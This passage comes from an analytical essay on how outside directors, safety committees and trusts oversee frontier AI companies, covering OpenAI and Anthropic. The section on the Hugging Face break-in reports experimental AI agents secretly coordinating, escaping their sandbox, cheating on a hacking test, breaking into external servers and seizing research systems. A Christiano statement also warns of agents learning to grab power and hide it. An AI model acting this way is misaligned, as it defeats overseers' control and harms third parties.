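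The court also considered what the board knew. Blue Bell made one product, and its main legal risk was food safety, yet according to the complaint the board had no system of its own for monitoring it (quoted in Willkie, 2019). Management had received reports of listeria in some plants, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of them. The court held that directors have wide freedom to design such a system but must make a good faith effort, "i.e., try". Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) explains that leaving compliance entirely to management may itself be a breach of duty.

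Dangerous model behaviour seems as central to an AI company as listeria is to an ice cream maker, so a board with no regular way to hear about it would be taking a legal risk. But the duty is easy to meet. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, assuming the allegations were true, and it did not require the board's system to work well. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats an old description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Blue Bell also worked under detailed food regulations, and far fewer rules apply to frontier models.

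Delaware has since moved back towards the exchanges' tests. A 2025 amendment created a "heightened" presumption in favour of a listed company's director if the board has decided that the director meets the exchange's standards and the director is not a party to the disputed deal. Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)* quotes the statute as requiring "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, nomination by someone with an interest in the deal is not by itself evidence against a director. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same reform in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026).

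The first ruling on the presumption, *Ayers v. Foley*, came on June 15, 2026. A shareholder objected to a grant of shares to a company's founder, arguing that three directors were too close to the founder to judge it. *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (Ra, 2026) reports that the directors had business ties to the founder, had invested alongside the founder and had collected board fees for a decade. The court found this insufficient. It also held that the presumption covers independence questions generally, not only the procedures for approving conflicted deals, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026).

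It is therefore unclear whether ties like those at Stanford would still count against the directors of a listed company. The presumption does not cover unlisted companies. Blue Bell was privately held, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, and the judges in that case examined friendships and favours in detail. If an AI company listed its shares, its directors' independence would become harder to challenge, even if nothing about the directors changed.

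### Four candidates for one seat

Suppose an AI company has one seat to fill on its safety committee. The directors who don't work for the company choose the members for fixed terms. Members may question any employee and order tests, and the committee can delay a release. There are four invented candidates:

- a lawyer who has been the chief executive's friend since university and owns no shares
- a professor of computer science whose laboratory gets $3 million a year from the company
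- a researcher who left the company eighteen months ago, warns publicly about AI and still owns shares in it
- a retired general with no technical training and no connection to the company

| Test | Friend | Professor | Former employee | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Money | Passes | Fails | Fails until they sell the shares | Passes |
| Social ties | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Passes |
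| Appointment and removal | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Evidence | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Authority | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Outlook | Probably fails | Unclear | Passes if open to approving a model | Passes |
| NYSE limits | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The friend is within every numerical limit, and Delaware's courts have disagreed about whether friendship compromises a director's independence. Strine cited an earlier decision that a fifteen-year personal and professional relationship did not by itself cast doubt on a director's independence. A friend may be able to tell the chief executive things that nobody else would dare to say, which is a good reason to keep them as a private adviser. On the committee, though, they would read the same briefing as everyone else, with less understanding and more sympathy for its author. Like the sixth reader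 in the earlier arithmetic, they would barely reduce the risk.

The professor's case shows how poorly the financial limits fit research. The NYSE does not count contributions to tax-exempt organisations, which include most universities. Even if it did, a university with $5 billion in revenue could receive $100 million a year before reaching the 2% limit, while $3 million could pay for the professor's whole laboratory, including students whose careers depend on it. Under the audit-committee rule, a $500 personal consulting fee would disqualify the professor, but the grant probably would not. The board could still decide that the grant is a material relationship, since the exchange's guidance mentions charitable ties, but that leaves the judgement to the company that pays the grant.

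However, the professor could read the test results, notice that a test was too easy, and design a harder one. If another funder took over the grant during the professor's term, the company would get most of this benefit with much less conflict of interest.

The former employee fails the simplest test of independence but may be the best choice, because they know which results staff tend to leave out of the summary and whom to ask for them. That gives them separate evidence, which can make even a mediocre reviewer valuable. After three years, the exchange's rule would clear both an employee who left in protest and one who, like Rankin, left full of gratitude.

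Choosing this person carries risks. They may hold a grudge, or have built a public reputation on predictions of disaster that would make it embarrassing to approve anything. Their shares bias them towards approval, but the two biases can't be relied on to cancel out. Selling the shares removes the financial bias. To guard against the other, the directors could ask the candidate before the appointment what evidence would persuade them that a model was safe enough, and look for someone else if the answer is "none".

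The general is the most independent of the four from management, but perhaps the least independent of the state, especially if the armed forces buy the company's models. (Paul Nakasone, the general on OpenAI's board, is a different case because he ran the National Security Agency.) After years of planning for accidents and hostile attacks, the general could be led to ask what happens if a safeguard fails, which engineers who trust the safeguard may have stopped asking. But someone has to explain the answer. If that person works for management, the general's right to see everything is of little use, because a test result doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the test was any good.

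A committee member's access to information and power to stop a launch would affect these results more than the choice of candidate. If management chose what the committee read and could launch over its objections, all four candidates would be close to useless, though the former employee would at least know what had been left out.

### When the experts have ties

A serious objection to strict independence rules is that they could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. In a young field, many of these people have worked for the companies that build the models or taken their money, or hope to. The companies also hold the models, the computers and the unpublished results, so someone who has kept a proper distance may have learned less. A committee chosen for its lack of ties would then know less and rely on management to explain the technology. That dependence could be worse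 than a financial one, because it doesn't appear on any disclosure form.

Audit committees face a milder version of this problem. Under the NYSE's rules, every member must understand finance or learn it within a reasonable time, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. Companies can find members who are both expert and independent because many accountants have never worked for them. Accountants also share a settled body of rules, so one from another industry can still spot a false entry. Specialists in the dangers of frontier models are scarcer, and they disagree about what a safe model would look like.

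A board can combine members who understand the safety tests with members who have nothing to lose by objecting. This works only if they share what they know, and experiments on groups whose members hold different pieces of information give reason to doubt that they will. The board's independence must also withstand outside challenge. Oracle's committee had two members, and Strine held that Grundfest's ties alone were enough to defeat its claim to independence. A company could reduce that risk by letting experts with ties advise the committee and question the staff, but not vote.

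Giving the committee its own paid staff is a better reply, because it changes where the committee gets its information. The audit-committee rule offers a model. A safety committee could hire a few researchers who run their own tests, report only to the committee and have a budget that management can't cut. The general would then have someone to ask. But these researchers would come from the same small field and might want a job at the company afterwards. Good staff also can't make up for compromised members, as the Oracle case showed.

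Cooling-off periods require a gap between a person's job at the company and their seat on the committee. Under a three-year rule, a researcher who left a company in December 2023 became eligible only in December 2026, without having worked there on any of its current models. Their knowledge of how management treats bad news probably stays accurate longer than their knowledge of the models. A shorter period, combined with a duty to sell all shares and stay out of decisions about their own past work, would preserve more of the expertise that made them worth appointing.

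The longer ban would make more sense after the term, when a member might otherwise go to work for the company. The NYSE's limits cover only past ties, but the hope of a future job can sway a member just as gratitude for an old one can, and banning future jobs doesn't deprive the committee of any knowledge. The member does give up some of the best-paid work in the field, and may want a higher fee in return. A high enough fee is itself a tie to the company. The two professors on Oracle's committee charged $250 an hour, less than they could have earned elsewhere, and still agreed to give up the fee if the court thought it compromised them.

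## OpenAI's outside directors and its safety committee

OpenAI is the longest test so far of whether outside directors can restrain a company that builds frontier models. In November 2023, its outside directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three of the directors worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of these three held shares in OpenAI.

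On November 17 the outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. They told the public that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

Toner gave examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. In a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI, McCauley testified to a "culture of lying" and accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to a news report that SarkariForms reposted. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023,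 testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed safety before release.

These witnesses all had reasons to be hard on Altman. Toner and McCauley were defending their own vote, and Murati now runs a rival company. But if Murati's account is right, the directors had good grounds to act. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, told the court that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying it needed none. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. Musk lost, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about OpenAI's turn from charity to moneymaking, so the result doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

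Much of what the outside directors knew came from inside the company. Sutskever later testified that he wrote them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on screenshots that Murati had supplied. The directors would have had a much weaker case against Altman if these two senior executives had been unwilling to share information without his knowledge.

The board soon reversed the dismissal. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees sincerely backed Altman, but they also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Under the deal that reinstated Altman, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret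 Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

Taylor and Summers then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. The lawyers had concluded that the old board had the power to fire Altman and did so because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. They also found that his conduct did not require dismissal, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or any warning to the people most affected. The review may well have been fair, but the directors in charge of it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so, like Oracle's committee of Stanford professors, they were poorly placed to convince anyone who doubted the findings.

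### What the vote achieved

The episode gives some support to the case for outside directors. Three part-time directors, with no shares and little help from management, learned enough to lose confidence in Altman, a famous and successful chief executive, and voted to remove him. A board of Altman's own staff would probably have done nothing. The outsiders held only three of the six seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote, which shows that insiders can also oppose a chief executive.

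The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop the engineers, who were the company's main asset, from leaving. They asked some 770 people to accept losing their chief executive, and probably a large sum of money, with only one vague sentence of explanation. Publishing their evidence might have persuaded some of the staff, but it might also have exposed Murati and Sutskever, and no one can say whether it would have worked.

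Delaying a model is a much smaller step for the safety committee than dismissing the chief executive was for the board. Staff keep their chief executive and investors lose some weeks of revenue, so a delay could hold even though Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 did not. Enforcing a delay would be harder if the chief executive defied the committee. The board's last resort would be dismissal, and that threat is probably weaker because Altman was reinstated within days.

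### A committee without the chief executive

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman and five employees sat on it. The company removed all six in September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members it named were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, once Sony's general counsel. Morris (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman's removal seemed to be a response to worries about conflicts of interest.

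The committee's powers grew as well. In May it could only make recommendations, but now it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman still sat on the full board. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a unified safety framework for its models, which would have given outside directors a say over the rules. But the rulebook OpenAI published the following April leaves changes to management.

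The new committee still got its information from inside the company. Management would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it would get regular reports on models already in use. Members would also meet staff from the safety and security teams. Those meetings could matter more than the briefings, since a researcher who is asked directly may mention something management left out. Whether that happens may depend on who chooses the researchers and whether an executive is in the room.

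### The agreement with two states

OpenAI next wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation. Since a charity controlled that business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the change. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's charter names all of humanity as its beneficiary. In October 2025, after about a year of review, both attorneys general dropped their objections in return for a list of promises. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

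Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits, which makes the rule much stricter than the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations.

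The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its members. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Previously, the board had granted the committee its powers and could have withdrawn them without telling anyone.

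The agreement also required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same condition: at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is hard to tell whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead if the committee says nothing, as it can under OpenAI's published rulebook.

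Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter thought the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than a week, which somewhat supports Weissman's view. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because of the rule that directors put the mission first on safety.

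### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had delayed models. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he added, the committee had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. Management had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript and, though generally critical of OpenAI, calls the testimony encouraging.

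So the committee's power to delay releases is real, at least when management goes along with it. Kolter did not name the models or explain what had worried the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee caught dangers that OpenAI's own testers had missed or asked for delays that the testers already wanted. Backing the testers would still be useful, since a tired safety team can gain a lot from a director's support.

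Management's lack of resistance is just as ambiguous. It may have accepted the two delays because it respects its safety committee, or because the committee asked only for what management was ready to give. Kolter spoke of having "requested" delays. The agreement with California lets the committee require them, but the difference would show only if management refused.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the committee had any part in that decision.

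### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both delays concerned releases. The most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed involved a model that it never meant to release.

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several experimental models in computer environments with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another in shared software, and then a way to reach the internet. In July, while trying to cheat on a difficult test of hacking skill, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

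OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests within days. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and the agents soon built another one.

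Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own and announced this the next day. The company has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

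The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. There is some reason to doubt it, because OpenAI admits that it handled and passed on those warnings poorly, and a warning that doesn't reach the executives in charge of an emergency is unlikely to reach four part-time directors. NASA's reviewers were in much the same position before Columbia's last flight.

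The committee's routine may have made this worse. OpenAI set it up to receive briefings on safety evaluations before major releases, so a research model that will never go on sale would not trigger one. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have asked for reports on experimental ones, but it would have had to know there was something to ask about.

More is known about the committee's role in the months after the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI (2026) added that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions, which were slowing research, and would discuss the review's results with the committee once it was complete. The full account that OpenAI published in August never mentions the committee, but the committee still deserves credit for the account's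 candour if it contributed to it. That candour is evident from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a damaging story based on the company's own technical report.

### Paul Christiano joins the board

On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

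Few people know AI safety better than Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and did early work on training models with human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US government's AI testing centre, where he is still a senior adviser. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in the centre's model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI. This protects the government's tests from a conflict of interest, but it also means the centre must run them without one of its best evaluators.

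Christiano is also far more worried than company directors usually admit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and calls these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Christiano argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that each improvement would then speed up the next, perhaps producing superintelligent systems within months. Meanwhile, companies train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to grab power and hide what they are doing. Christiano writes that recent incidents suggest this danger is no longer only theoretical.

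Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it a great deal if it "rises to the occasion". In the statement, he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices, and he asks the public to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can check. This is sensible advice because the committee meets in private.

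Christiano looks like a sincere dissenter, which should make him more useful to the committee than an appointed devil's advocate. But his outlook can differ only so much, because he spent four years at OpenAI and has worked alongside many of the people whose judgement he will now review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside evaluators had started work inside the company in November 2026. One of them, METR, began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano may well share any blind spot common to this small circle.

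### Testing the present committee

The safety committee has five members, Christiano and the four named in 2024. *Not For Private Gain* listed the directors' business interests shortly before Christiano joined, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, added more.

| Member | Background | Known ties to OpenAI | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | None on the critics' lists | Observer |
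| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora is a major customer; personal stake in a supplier | Full member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | None on the critics' lists | Full member |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | None on the critics' lists | Full member |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Employee from 2017 to 2021 | Observer |

Nobody on the committee works for OpenAI, and Christiano left the company long enough ago to meet a stock exchange's independence rule on past employment. It is unclear from the Foundation's announcement whether Christiano kept any shares from working there.

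Financial ties are more of a problem. D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with the states. A long delay to OpenAI's models could hurt both Quora and Cerebras. But D'Angelo is also the only member who has shown a willingness to dismiss Altman, having voted to do so in 2023. A rule that excluded everyone with a business tie would have kept him off the committee.

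All five members also share a less obvious financial tie. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. That stake pays for the Foundation's work on curing diseases and on protecting society from AI's dangers, so even a director who has no shares of any kind but cares about those causes has a reason to want the company to prosper. The rule that only the mission counts on safety matters is meant to deal with this, but directors who are forbidden to argue from the share price will still know what it is.

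The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, with Kolter and Christiano the only exceptions. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that this overlap leaves the Foundation overwhelmingly conflicted and that adding one director shortly before the deadline was the bare minimum, but it accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the agreement. California's text can be read as asking for more, because it refers to one "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, and every director at that time except Kolter sat on both boards.

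OpenAI has come closest to answering in the Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment. The Foundation described the appointment as building on the commitments made to the two states, and said it believes governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". A year earlier, OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. A better defence is that, on safety, directors owe the same duty on both boards, so a person who sits on both does not have to choose between the mission and the shareholders. Foundation-only directors also hold two of the five seats on the safety committee, which does the detailed work.

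That defence addresses loyalty but not correlated error. If the company's board misjudges a model, the Foundation's board is supposed to catch the mistake, but nine of its eleven members sit on both boards and will already have made it. Altman is one of the nine, so he has a vote on who oversees the safety of his own company. Two members of a five-person committee can't outvote the other three, but they can ask awkward questions and resign publicly if the others ignore them.

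The committee's strongest feature is its authority, and few safety bodies at AI companies have demonstrated as much. It can halt a release on its own judgement, even if the release falls within the company's risk thresholds, and it has requested and obtained two delays.

The committee's access to evidence is its weakest point. The members are part-time, and management supplies most of what they read. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings helps only if the executives tell that board the truth, and in 2023 the directors concluded that the executives had not. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any staff of its own. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before. Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of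 OpenAI that "ensures safety". Employees sometimes write to the committee directly. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other bodies. But they wrote it after losing their jobs, and a safety committee should hear from the people who run the tests earlier than that.

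The agreement with California requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and unpublished research. If the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation has not visibly used this power, but it could require the company to provide a team of testers who work only for the safety committee and have their own access to experimental models. The testers might still be OpenAI employees hoping to return to their old teams, so the committee would need control over their pay and their next jobs. The request would have to come from the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven members also direct the company that would bear the cost.

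## Anthropic's trust and other outside boards

Nine of the eleven people who oversee OpenAI's directors are also directors themselves. By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, none of whom sits on the company's board or works for the company. Their main power is to choose most of the directors. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up outside boards to advise them, while Meta set up an outside board and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts.

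### One share, four directors

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it started by asking who can hold directors to account. Shareholders can remove or sue directors, which gives directors good reason to put shareholders' money first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by demanding better terms. But the public has no contract with an AI company and can't charge it for the risks it creates, which Anthropic thought might be unusually large. The trust was meant to add "a different kind of stockholder", one whose interest is the company's mission.

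The trust holds a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's stock-market listing, the share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is currently four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and only the trustees in office vote on who comes next. Before choosing, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to the company's outside lawyers (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

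Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they may still hope for a job there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had gone easy on the company, but the other trustees now know that serving on the trust can lead to an executive post. A ban on later employment at the company would remove that temptation.

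The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' secrets, or when the cost would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's charter, gives two examples: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Such warnings give the trustees time to act through their directors. But both examples concern who controls Anthropic or its models, and the company could release a dangerous model without taking either step.

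If the trustees neglect their duties, few people can take them to court. The trust serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries, so its terms allow enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This may be ordinary drafting for a Delaware trust of this kind, but it leaves enforcement to people who would often profit if the trustees were lax. By contrast, California can take OpenAI to court over its promises.

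### The fourth seat

At first the trust could elect one of the board's five directors, and it was to elect a majority within four years. It reached that majority in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The majority lasted about five weeks. In May, Jay Kreps, another of the directors chosen by the trust, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter then in force allowed the chief executive to break a tie, as loops points out. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

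So for at least five months the trust could have restored its majority but had not, while Anthropic released new models and prepared to sell shares to the public. A careful search takes time. The trustees could presumably have filled the seat within days in an emergency, but a director appointed then would have known very little about the company. The trust exists for rare, extreme events, and it lacked a majority during a period when such an event could easily have occurred.

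There is a further catch. The trust elects four directors, but one of these seats is "designated". If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Listed companies normally need independent directors there, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's own power over the board, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

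The trust has four of the seven seats, so it would lose its majority without the designated seat. If the committee objects, the employees decide who fills that seat. They include the safety researchers who know the models best, and they might protect a good director from foolish trustees. But many of them presumably own shares, and employees can side strongly with a chief executive against outside directors, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

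### Founders, shareholders and the trust's survival

Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to remove the trust or change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust's power grows, and has reportedly reached 85% of the voting power. Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by arguing that people rarely get a new institution right on the first try, and called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

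The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* based its case against the trust mainly on this clause. It argued that if shareholders can abolish the trust, the trustees can act only in ways shareholders will tolerate, and that outsiders could not judge how serious the problem was without seeing the terms. A commenter on the essay distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. OpenAI's old board was the second kind, since nobody disputed its right to dismiss Altman.

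The listing has changed who poses the threat. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new structure, the seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

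If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the 85%, investors can no longer abolish the trust without them. To abolish it, the founders would need about 70% of the votes attached to ordinary shares, some of which they own. They may also have an easier route, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

This has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. Investors who want a faster launch now have little power over the trust. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions an independent body would most need to check. They also each own about 240 million ordinary shares in Anthropic, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

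Some of the most important terms were still secret shortly before the listing, and may remain so. In early October the public could not read the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to be party to. loops worried that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, made a similar complaint two weeks later, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

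The prospectus explains the share classes in detail, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that it does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing does deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

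### How the trust could stop a release

Anthropic's safety policy fills the gap by giving the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. To overrule them, the trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong, then either persuade their directors to intervene or replace them. The directors would have to win a vote, and the chief executive would have to comply. This could take weeks.

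The trust still has some power. Four directors chosen by the trust can dismiss the chief executive, and ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. A chief executive who knows this may be more careful from the start. Anthropic had this kind of influence in mind when it wrote that the trust could make sure its leaders had an incentive to test models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and not only to be first to market. Trustees also advise management on major decisions, and their private advice may sometimes have more effect than a vote. Outsiders have no good way to measure that influence, since advice that management accepts often looks like management's own idea.

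If Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument to release a model, its policy requires the trustees' explicit approval. In other cases, a release can go ahead if the trustees say nothing. The approval requirement is the trust's most useful power over a single model, but it comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can revise.

### An economist, an astrophysicist and a drug company chief

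The prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first five trustees but has since left. The four trustees in office at the listing had made their names outside AI safety:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank
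- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating

The directors they oversee have similar backgrounds. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell was the chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before working in the White House. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

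Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not "an AI safety body", which seems right. One could reply that the trustees' job is to judge people, and that they can choose a sensible director without knowing how to test a model for deception. Some of their experience also carries over. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where companies must show that a product is safe before selling it. Stubbs has worked on results that contradicted what most of the field believed.

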